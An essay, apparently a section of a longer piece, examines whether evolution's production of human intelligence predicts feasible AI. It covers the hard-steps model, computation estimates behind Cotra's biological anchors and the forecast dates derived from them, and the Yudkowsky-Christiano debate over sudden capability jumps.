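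Human-level intelligence appears to have evolved only once. This might be because the last stretch was hard, or because the first species to reach it prevented others from following. Humans became the dominant tool-users and have driven many species to extinction, so even if human-level intelligence evolved easily from crow-level intelligence, most civilisations might still find that no other species on their planet had reached it. Neanderthals may also have reached human-level intelligence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues mention the possibility that several human-like species evolved and one drove out the rest in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), although researchers disagree about whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

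### Carter's hard-steps model

The date at which humans appeared is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that evolution had taken about half the Sun's lifetime to produce a scientific civilisation. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so he thought evolution should typically be either much faster or much slower than this. If it were much faster, people should find themselves on a young planet. Carter concluded that it is typically much slower, and that people live on one of the rare planets where it produced a scientific civilisation within the star's lifetime.

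Carter explained evolution's slowness by supposing that it had to pass through a few hard steps. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable, while other transitions happen quickly enough to ignore. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), his later update, describes hard steps as "against the odds within the allowed time".

The model makes a prediction about when the last step occurs on a successful planet. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, each of which can happen only after the one before. Step *i* has a small, constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The chance that the steps happen at any particular set of moments, in the right order, is then approximately proportional to λ₁λ₂…λₙ, whatever those moments are. All correctly ordered sets of moments are about equally likely. Adding up those that finish by time *t* gives:

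P(finished by *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *tⁿ* ÷ *n*!

To find the chance that a planet finished by *t*, given that it finished by the end of its habitable period *T*, divide this by the same expression for *T*. The λs and the *n*! cancel:

P(finished by *t*, given finished by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*

Another way to see this is to imagine *n* darts landing at random along a line of length *T*. The rightmost dart lands before *t* only if all of them do, and each has a *t*/*T* chance of doing so.

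The economist Robin Hanson used the model to test how many hard steps there could have been. If life had 4.4 billion years to produce humans and Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, then *t*/*T*, the fraction of the available time that had passed when humans appeared, is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of completing them all as early as humans did is 0.8⁷, or 21%.

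Something with a 21% chance happens quite often, so this result doesn't justify treating seven as the maximum, as people sometimes do. It is better to compare how well each number of steps, *n*, predicts the actual date. This is proportional to *n* × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, and the last column below compares it with the prediction for a single step.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing this early | Fit to the actual date, compared with one step |
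|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.00000003 |

The date when humans appeared best fits four or five improbable steps in evolution, but it fits anything from two to ten almost as well. It does rule out hundreds, because if every small improvement in the brain had been improbable, humans would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period.

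The estimated number of steps depends heavily on *T*. Carter first used the Sun's full lifetime of about 10 billion years and got one or two steps. Later work suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable much sooner, which allows more steps. Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four.

### What the timing leaves open

The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) explains why with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we look only at the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour. The result would be much the same if one of them normally took a million years. A single evolutionary step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is therefore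 as compatible with the date as a step with odds of 1 in 10.

The model can also be used to estimate when hard steps are likely to have occurred. Suppose there were seven and the last was the appearance of humans. The other six would be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%, but there is a better than even chance that at least one fell within the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses.

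Engineers can ignore many of the candidate hard steps in evolution. Shulman points out that they don't have to invent multicellular life, since they already have computers. He also notes that animal nervous systems are comparatively easy to study, which should help with any difficulty evolution had already overcome in other animals. A hard step between chimpanzees and humans would be more worrying, and the model doesn't rule one out.

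The simple model assumes that life never loses an evolutionary step, but a disaster can wipe out the organisms that carry it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include such losses. Frequent disasters would favour planets that completed the steps quickly, so using the simple model might lead us to underestimate the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom think the error is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because planets with more time also have more chances to succeed.

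### The case for no hard steps

Mills and colleagues offered a different explanation for why humans appeared so late in a February 2025 *Science Advances* paper, arguing that there may have been no hard steps. They focus on five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

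They give three other reasons why a step might appear unique. One is that other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable traces. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the structures that carry out photosynthesis. Then they found an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

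The first lineage to take a step may also fill all the available space, leaving none for a second, or it may destroy the conditions that made the step possible. For example, life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later added it.

Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for them. Based on the highest-altitude human settlements, they estimate that people need at least 53% to 59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. An open fire needs even more, almost 88% of the present level. Complex cells and animals probably also couldn't appear until oxygen rose, though they needed far less. On this account, Carter was wrong to treat Earth as an unchanging background. Mills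 and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, and don't claim to have disproved that model.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that they haven't explained the spacing of the candidate steps. The steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both facts. Hanson thinks the match between the gaps and the remaining time would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

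The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. By Mills and colleagues' dates, the longest gap between the five candidates is only two to three times the shortest. Hard steps would be evenly spaced on average, but individual gaps would vary so widely that four random gaps would all fall within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten. Researchers have also chosen candidates partly because they are well spaced, and rejected others for being too close together. The length of time left is harder for Mills and colleagues to explain away, but it is a single, very uncertain number.

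Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that the planet caused long delays, and adds them to the model. If delays took up a total of Δ years, the last of *n* steps should occur on average at:

(*nT* + Δ) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through it, the estimate is four hard steps with no delay, or between two and three with a delay of 1.5 billion years. Watson thinks the most likely hard steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no basic reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

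Astronomers may eventually be able to test whether photosynthesis is a hard step. If it is, planets with oxygen-rich air should be extremely rare. If Mills and colleagues are right, many planets with life should develop such air, given enough time. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson suggests looking for it together with gases such as methane.

The outcome of the debate over hard steps matters less for AI than it might seem. If there were no hard steps, the second premise of the evolutionary argument is well supported. If the hard steps were photosynthesis and complex cells, intelligence is rare in the universe for reasons that don't affect engineers. Only a hard step in the evolution of brains would count against AI, and only the last of Watson's three candidates would be such a step.

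### What the argument adds now

When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He put the chance of reaching it by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it came within three decades. Evolution's success was then among the main reasons to think human-level AI was possible. AI systems now solve very hard mathematics problems and translate large programs from one programming language to another, so forecasters have more direct evidence than evolution.

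Language models' ability to write and program is evidence that avoids the selection effect, because people could easily have lived in a world where computers never learned to do either, just as they could have lived in one without sonar. But this evidence isn't independent of human evolution, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Their success doesn't show that a search could have found language and mathematics without people to learn from, but engineers don't need to show this because they already have the text.

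The evolutionary argument is now most useful for the abilities that machines still lack. Current models struggle to keep learning over long periods without losing old skills, and to understand what hands do with objects. Crows, elephants and octopuses can all learn throughout their lives and handle physical objects. These abilities evolved in several lineages, which is evidence that they are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. If there was a hard step between crows and humans, it would involve abilities like language and abstract reasoning, where machines have made the most progress.

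Together, the two kinds of evidence make it unlikely that an almost impossible problem still lies ahead. The main remaining doubt is that the wormlike ancestor's neurons may have had some property that was extremely hard to evolve and that artificial networks lack. If so, engineers might keep failing to match the way animals learn, even as their systems improve at mathematics and programming.

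## Estimating how much computation evolution used

Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence in software needs to know how much computation it would take to repeat natural selection's search on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated this in 2012 to see whether computers would soon be fast enough to do it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 to get a rough upper limit on the computation needed to train a very capable AI system.

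### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because testing candidates takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and testing a brain means running it. They start with 10¹⁹ insects and give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to cover other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and reach 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since all the people alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

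The simulation has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so a year of animal life has to pass every 32 milliseconds. If each neuron needs *c* FLOP/s in real time, the computer needs:

10²⁵ neurons × *c* × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ × *c* FLOP/s

The value of *c* depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
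|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3×10⁴¹–3×10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3×10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4×10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4×10⁵⁰–4×10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end seems a thousand times too low. At 10³¹ FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes of simulated time, while the least computationally demanding model they describe needs at least one per second.

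The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which just reaches 10³¹ FLOP/s, so their conclusion is clearly true only if the lower end is 10³⁴.

Their figures are rates, so they depend on how long the run lasts. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the FLOP/s of a one-year run but the same total FLOP. Training runs are usually compared by total FLOP, so the last column is the relevant comparison.

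Engineers might need much less computation than these estimates suggest, because they could avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose between these. With savings of 25 orders, even the most detailed simulation would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is less than the gigawatt data centre described earlier could supply. If the savings were only 5 orders, even the least demanding simulation would far exceed that data centre's capacity.

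### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history.

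She multiplied three numbers:

1. **Time.** Nervous systems probably appeared about 600 million years ago, when animals separated from other complex life. That is about 2×10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.
2. **Population.** She assumes that the average ancestor was about as small as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Estimates of today's nematode population range from 10²⁰ to 10²².
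3. **Computation per animal.** The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each animal.

The population therefore performs 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which over 10¹⁶ seconds comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. By the same method, the 7 billion people alive in 2020 performed about 7×10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the worms. But the human population has been in the billions for only a tiny part of those 600 million years.

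The blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The correct figure is 10⁴¹, which Cotra's report gives both in the calculation and as the median of the resulting distribution. Alexander's figure matches an estimate by Ege Erdil, made by another method and listed among the alternatives to Cotra's in Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

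Cotra's total is close to the 3×10⁴¹ that Shulman and Bostrom get from their least computationally demanding neuron model, though the inputs differ. Cotra assumes the worms have only about 3×10²³ neurons in total, but she allows each neuron about 33 FLOP/s. The totals would no longer agree if Shulman and Bostrom used the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which would raise their total by a factor of a million.

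### The other anchors and their weights

The evolution anchor gets little weight in Cotra's forecast. Most of the weight goes to three versions of a calculation that assumes a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about ten times the computation of a brain. The versions differ in horizon length, which is how much experience is needed to determine whether the network did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a business. In the middle version, a typical training example lasts 32,000 seconds (about nine hours) and the network needs roughly 10¹⁴ of them, so training takes 3×10³⁴ FLOP.

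| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome: a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Network, lessons of minutes to days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, lessons of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
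| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The 10% on evolution is the chance that the requirement is roughly the evolution anchor, rather than much more or much less computation. This differs from Cotra's 90% chance that evolution's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. One of her reasons for the 90% is that programs had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which the worms would perform in a hundredth of a second.

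She could have argued for an anchor below 10⁴¹, since engineers would presumably search more efficiently than evolution. She kept the anchor at 10⁴¹ partly because the calculation may underestimate the computation evolution used. It omits the chemical signalling that came before neurons, and in an animal with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

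The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain performs in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought training would probably take about a thousand times as much even if this was the right anchor, so she put the median at 10²⁷ FLOP. Models already needed far more data than a person, and babies may be born with useful knowledge that a network has to learn. She also cited a comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts, in which human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

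Cotra then reduced the probability of the lowest estimates, because if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have spent the money and become very rich. That moved the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. People who cite "the lifetime anchor" may therefore mean either 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in one life, or 10²⁸ FLOP, the ten thousand times larger amount she thought it would take to train a comparable machine.

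### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's calculation includes the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that intelligence evolved through contact with a complicated world, which a computer would also have to simulate. If that simulation takes enough computation, the total could exceed 10⁴¹.

Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the computation for two of his examples. A computer that can run the game *Minecraft* performs up to 5×10¹¹ FLOP/s, and running it for a billion years would add about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. An atmospheric simulation on a Japanese supercomputer ran at 4×10¹³ FLOP/s, which would add about 4×10²⁹ FLOP over the same period. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

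These additions are small because each assumes a single computer for the whole planet. Giving every worm its own *Minecraft* machine would raise the total to 5×10⁴⁸ FLOP. The usual reply to Sempere is to divide the computation by area instead. A simulation that already uses 10²⁵ FLOP/s for neurons can use another 4×10²⁴ for the world without changing the order of magnitude. This provides about 10¹² FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, comparable to a good graphics card. That is probably enough for convincing landscapes, but it amounts to only 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings.

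Cotra expected an environment to need much less computation than the minds in it. This is true of text, which needs almost no simulation, and may be true of simple games. Nobody has shown that it is true of an environment in which intelligence could evolve from nothing, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on estimating the simplest one that would work. At the opposite extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate everything atom by atom. Allowing one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁰ people, and multiplying by a million for everything else, gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Few of those atoms can have mattered to the evolution of intelligence, so this number mainly shows how widely estimates can vary.

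### Estimates from sunlight

Erdil avoided counting animals by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a known energy supply. The planet has about 4×10²⁴ joules available a year. At the temperature of outer space, Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, would allow 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then lowered this number for four reasons. The Earth is about a hundred times warmer than outer space, each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy, and less than a hundredth of the energy goes into anything relevant. He arrived at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

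Ahuja and Schmidt used human energy efficiency instead of Landauer's limit, assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth does no more computing than a joule in a human body or brain. They got an upper bound of 2×10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body's energy and 6×10⁴⁰ using the brain's. Both bounds would make Cotra's estimate too high, but they are below it by no more than a factor of six. Their best guesses were lower, about 2×10³⁷ and 9×10³⁷.

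These bounds don't follow from the method as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it. Erdil's energy supply comes to 4×10³³ joules over a billion years. At the 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP worked out earlier for the brain, the bound should be 2×10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the published one. The same check on the body's figure, at 100 watts, gives 4×10⁴⁶ FLOP, more than two million times the published bound. An additional reduction may explain the difference, but without a reason for it, the bounds are poor evidence that Cotra's figure is too high. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft.

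Energy also limits only the computation that animals performed, and simulating an animal may take far more. Running the most detailed neuron models in Shulman and Bostrom's range at natural speed would take 10³⁵ FLOP/s. At the brain's energy per FLOP, this would use about ten thousand times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so real neurons must have used less. An estimate of the computation evolution used can therefore be right but much too low for someone who wants to repeat evolution.

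Erdil also thought that correcting for luck (observation selection effects) could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, but would not raise it if the abilities that matter evolved within the last 10 million years. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3% because evolution is such an inefficient search.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to discard the anchors. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his argument, AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, such as the transformer, and the first transformative system will use methods that nobody could describe in 2020. Calculating how much computation the methods of 2020 would need is therefore like asking how large a computer ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would need to match GPT-3. Alexander compared using the anchors to a Victorian scientist predicting the date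 of the first spaceship by working out when ships, at their current rate of growth, will be as large as the Moon.

Yudkowsky expected the new methods to arrive sooner than the anchors implied. Carl Shulman and others replied that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after there is enough computing power to use them. If so, hardware growth can predict progress even though the algorithms keep changing.

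The objection weakens the anchor more as an estimate of when AI will arrive than as an upper limit on computation. Better methods can only reduce the computation an AI system needs, so they can't make 10⁴¹ too low. That figure might still be too low if 2020 methods couldn't make use of that much computation. Cotra allowed for this with part of her last 10% of probability.

### From an amount of computation to a date

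To get a date from an anchor, a forecaster needs a starting point and a rate of growth. The usual measure is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If an algorithm halves the computation needed for the same result, effective compute doubles. The time to reach a target is:

years = log(target ÷ start) ÷ log(yearly growth)

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would require 3×10¹⁷ times as much computation. Alexander reports that Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, while later data from the research group Epoch showed it growing 10.7 times a year. In the later data, computation itself grew 3.6 times a year, compared with the 2.8 times that the forecasts imply, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year,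 compared with 1.3 times in the forecasts.

| Growth assumed | Factor per year | Year effective compute reaches 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier forecasts | 3.6 | about 2051 |
| With only computation corrected | 4.7 | about 2046 |
| With only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | about 2039 |
| With both corrected | 10.7 | about 2037 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by 12 years, compared with 5 for correcting the computation alone.

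The growth rate also determines how far the disputes about the anchor shift the date. Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under a year at the faster one. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ would therefore delay the date by seven years or four, and Ahuja and Schmidt's lower bound would bring it forward by about a year. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said her estimate of the computation needed covered about 22 orders of magnitude. Crossing that range would take 40 years at the slower rate and 21 at the faster one.

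The calculation's worst fault is that it assumes growth never slows. Seventeen years of growth at 3.6 times a year would take the actual computation in one training run from 3×10²³ to about 10³³ FLOP. A gigawatt data centre of the kind described earlier could do about 2×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if its chips achieved 40% of their peak. Unless chips became much more efficient, reaching 10³³ in the same time would take around 400,000 of these data centres, using about a hundred times the world's present electricity supply. Algorithms would also have to become 100 million times as efficient, including at whatever kind of search the evolution anchor represents, and measurements on language models give little reason to expect that.

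The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment and the time the search would take. Generations have to run one after another, so a run could take more than a few years even with enough total computation. The date is when the anchor that requires the most computation would become affordable, so transformative AI would arrive earlier if one of the others is right. The middle network anchor, at 3×10³⁴ FLOP, would become affordable in about 2040 at the slower rate and 2031 at the faster one.

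### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, based on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Davidson's version of the model with Epoch's data. Putting the new growth rates into that version gives a date of 2030.

Cotra based her slow rate for algorithms mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra chose an even slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test with a clear score would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Alexander explains that progress towards transformative AI was faster instead, because by 2019 matching AlexNet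 was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on the hardest tasks still had many. Over six years, improving 1.3 times a year makes algorithms about 5 times as efficient, while improving 3 times a year makes them about 700 times as efficient.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other main component. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that the model also used single values for such quantities where it should have used ranges. Partly for this reason, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

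Alexander thinks the rest of the method held up well, because computation drove progress and grew about as fast as Cotra expected. He also finds that the strange anchors hardly affected the result, since the very high and very low ones cancel out, and keeping only the middle network anchor gives almost the same answer.

Some critics reply that this excuses too much. If the amount of computation in nematodes is irrelevant to building AI, including it should make readers doubt the reasoning behind the other anchors, even if its effect cancels out. They also think Yudkowsky deserves more credit, because much of the progress since 2024 came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a forecast of training computation doesn't include. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind, though he agrees that Yudkowsky was right to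 expect AI before 2050.

The critics are right that the corrected forecast hasn't yet been tested. Alexander thinks 2030 is a good answer because it agrees with what many people in the field now believe, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows how much computation it takes. The data from 2020 to 2025 show that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but not that her anchors were right.

### The anchor beside today's training runs

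Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At the rate Cotra estimates for worms, evolution did that much computation in two seconds. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, are above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten seconds of evolution or a hundred human lifetimes. The evolution anchor is still 15 orders of magnitude larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gigawatt data centre would need about 11 trillion years to reach it.

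That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become 3 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 2×10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is nearly 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, but slightly above 10²⁸, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. No system has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, which is weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, though half of that anchor's probability lay above the median.

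GPT-4 could write essays and programs, though its training used only about as much computation as a second or two of evolution. This is good evidence that training such abilities takes far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, provided that the training can use human text. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that if intelligence really required as much computation as the evolution anchor assumes, we would expect a model trained with so little to be about as clever as a worm.

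## Judging whether human evolution predicts sudden jumps in AI

The evolution anchor adds up computation over hundreds of millions of years, but human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only in the last 1% of that time. Some forecasters expect AI to progress in the same way, slowly for a long time and then in a sudden jump. Whether they are right depends on why humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees.

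### Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out most of the reasoning behind this expectation. In order, the steps are:

1. Natural selection improves brains by a slow, blind search, which worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals.
2. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few hundred thousand generations ago. Human brains are about four times as large but have nearly the same anatomy.
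3. The difference in achievement is enormous. Humans have landed on the Moon.
4. So brains didn't become much harder to improve as they got better.
5. Engineers can plan, so improving an AI system should be no harder for them than improving a brain was for natural selection.
6. Small improvements to AI may therefore bring large jumps in power.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth step with fossils and with the brain's energy use. By his dates, the change from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change to modern humans took 1.8 million more. If each advance had needed ten times as long as the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient design would have led to smaller brains that did the same work,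 but brains grew.

He also uses the standard result that a mutation giving its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. The 240,000 generations since the split are enough for about 270 such changes one after another, or more if some spread at the same time. If the benefit of each change had become tiny, hardly any would have spread.

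This is good evidence that returns didn't collapse, but steady returns don't amount to a jump. Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains probably grew stronger as human ancestors did more with them, so more selection could have produced proportionally more intelligence. The sixth step also requires that a small difference in ability can make a huge difference in power. Yudkowsky later argued for this, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

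### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, attributes the gap to a change in what natural selection favoured, in a passage quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He points out that a chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing tools, doing science or building on what earlier generations knew. Selection therefore did little to improve those skills, and simple changes could have improved them a great deal. Once the skills began to matter, they improved quickly. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains enormously.

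Suppose a company trains a model only on chess for years, then spends a week training it to translate. Its translation score will leap that week because nobody had worked on translation before. Christiano thinks the human leap happened for a similar reason. But AI developers constantly try to make their systems useful, so they should find most simple improvements early, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

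Yudkowsky replied that small changes with very wide effects must nevertheless exist. Natural selection added a modest number of genes to an ape, and the resulting species could master chemistry and nuclear physics, which none of its ancestors had practised. He thinks AI developers could come across a similar change. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, contained few new ideas by his account, yet it broke the earlier trend in computer Go.

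A commenter on an essay by AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that such changes probably existed, since humans evolved somehow, but says what matters is whether AI developers would miss similar ones. Ngo thinks they might. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book, *Perceptrons*, criticised them. A late discovery can also have a larger effect, because more computing power is available by then. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, an idea found five years late can be applied with about 600 times as much. Developers also can't always measure what they want. If they train on whatever is easy to score and hope that other skills follow, they miss such changes, as natural selection did.

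Ngo also mentions a point in Christiano's favour. An animal has to do everything for itself, but people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system with serious weaknesses can still be worth a lot. For example, the instances that translated Bun relied on a programmer to supply the rules and correct their shared mistakes.

### How knowledge began to accumulate

Much of the technological gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from differences between their societies rather than their brains. *Chimpanzee material culture* reports that chimpanzee communities have different tool-kits, and calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. All humans were foragers until about 12,000 years ago. The 480 generations since then are too few for the mutation in Yudkowsky's example, which has a 3% fitness advantage,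 to spread through half a million people. Some genes did change faster. Yudkowsky cites a claim that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began, but he suspects that much of this change was for things like digesting milk and wheat. Better brains therefore can't explain much of the technological progress between the first farms and the Moon landing.

People could keep what others had learned, and Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that accurate copying matters a great deal for this. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore quickly make culture much more valuable, without any sudden change in the brain.

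Ngo gives rough odds for three explanations of why other animals never evolved human-like cultural skills. He puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection on individuals didn't favour these skills, 40% on their being of little use without human-level memory and social understanding, and 15% on their being too complicated for other animals to evolve. If either of the last two is right, AI could also advance abruptly once it had the skills that other skills depend on.

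Gaining the ability to pass on knowledge may have been a leap that can happen only once. Language models start with a large part of humanity's written knowledge, so they can't repeat it. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have exhausted the benefits of sharing knowledge, since they can't copy skills from one brain to another. He admits that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect copying. But printing brought large gains long after speech and writing, which suggests that better sharing still helps. AI systems could make a similar gain if instances began to learn from each other between model versions.

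### The ladder of brain sizes

Forecasters have also used animals to estimate how much capability each tenfold increase in computation adds. A common sequence runs from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and non-human primates to humans, with about ten times as many neurons at each step. The two ends fit this pattern well, since six tenfold increases from a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons give 100 billion, and humans have 86 billion.

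Moving an AI system up one step, to a network ten times as large, takes a hundred times as much training computation, because developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, training computation takes about 3.6 years to increase a hundredfold. Ten times the computation is enough for a network only about three times as large, or half a step.

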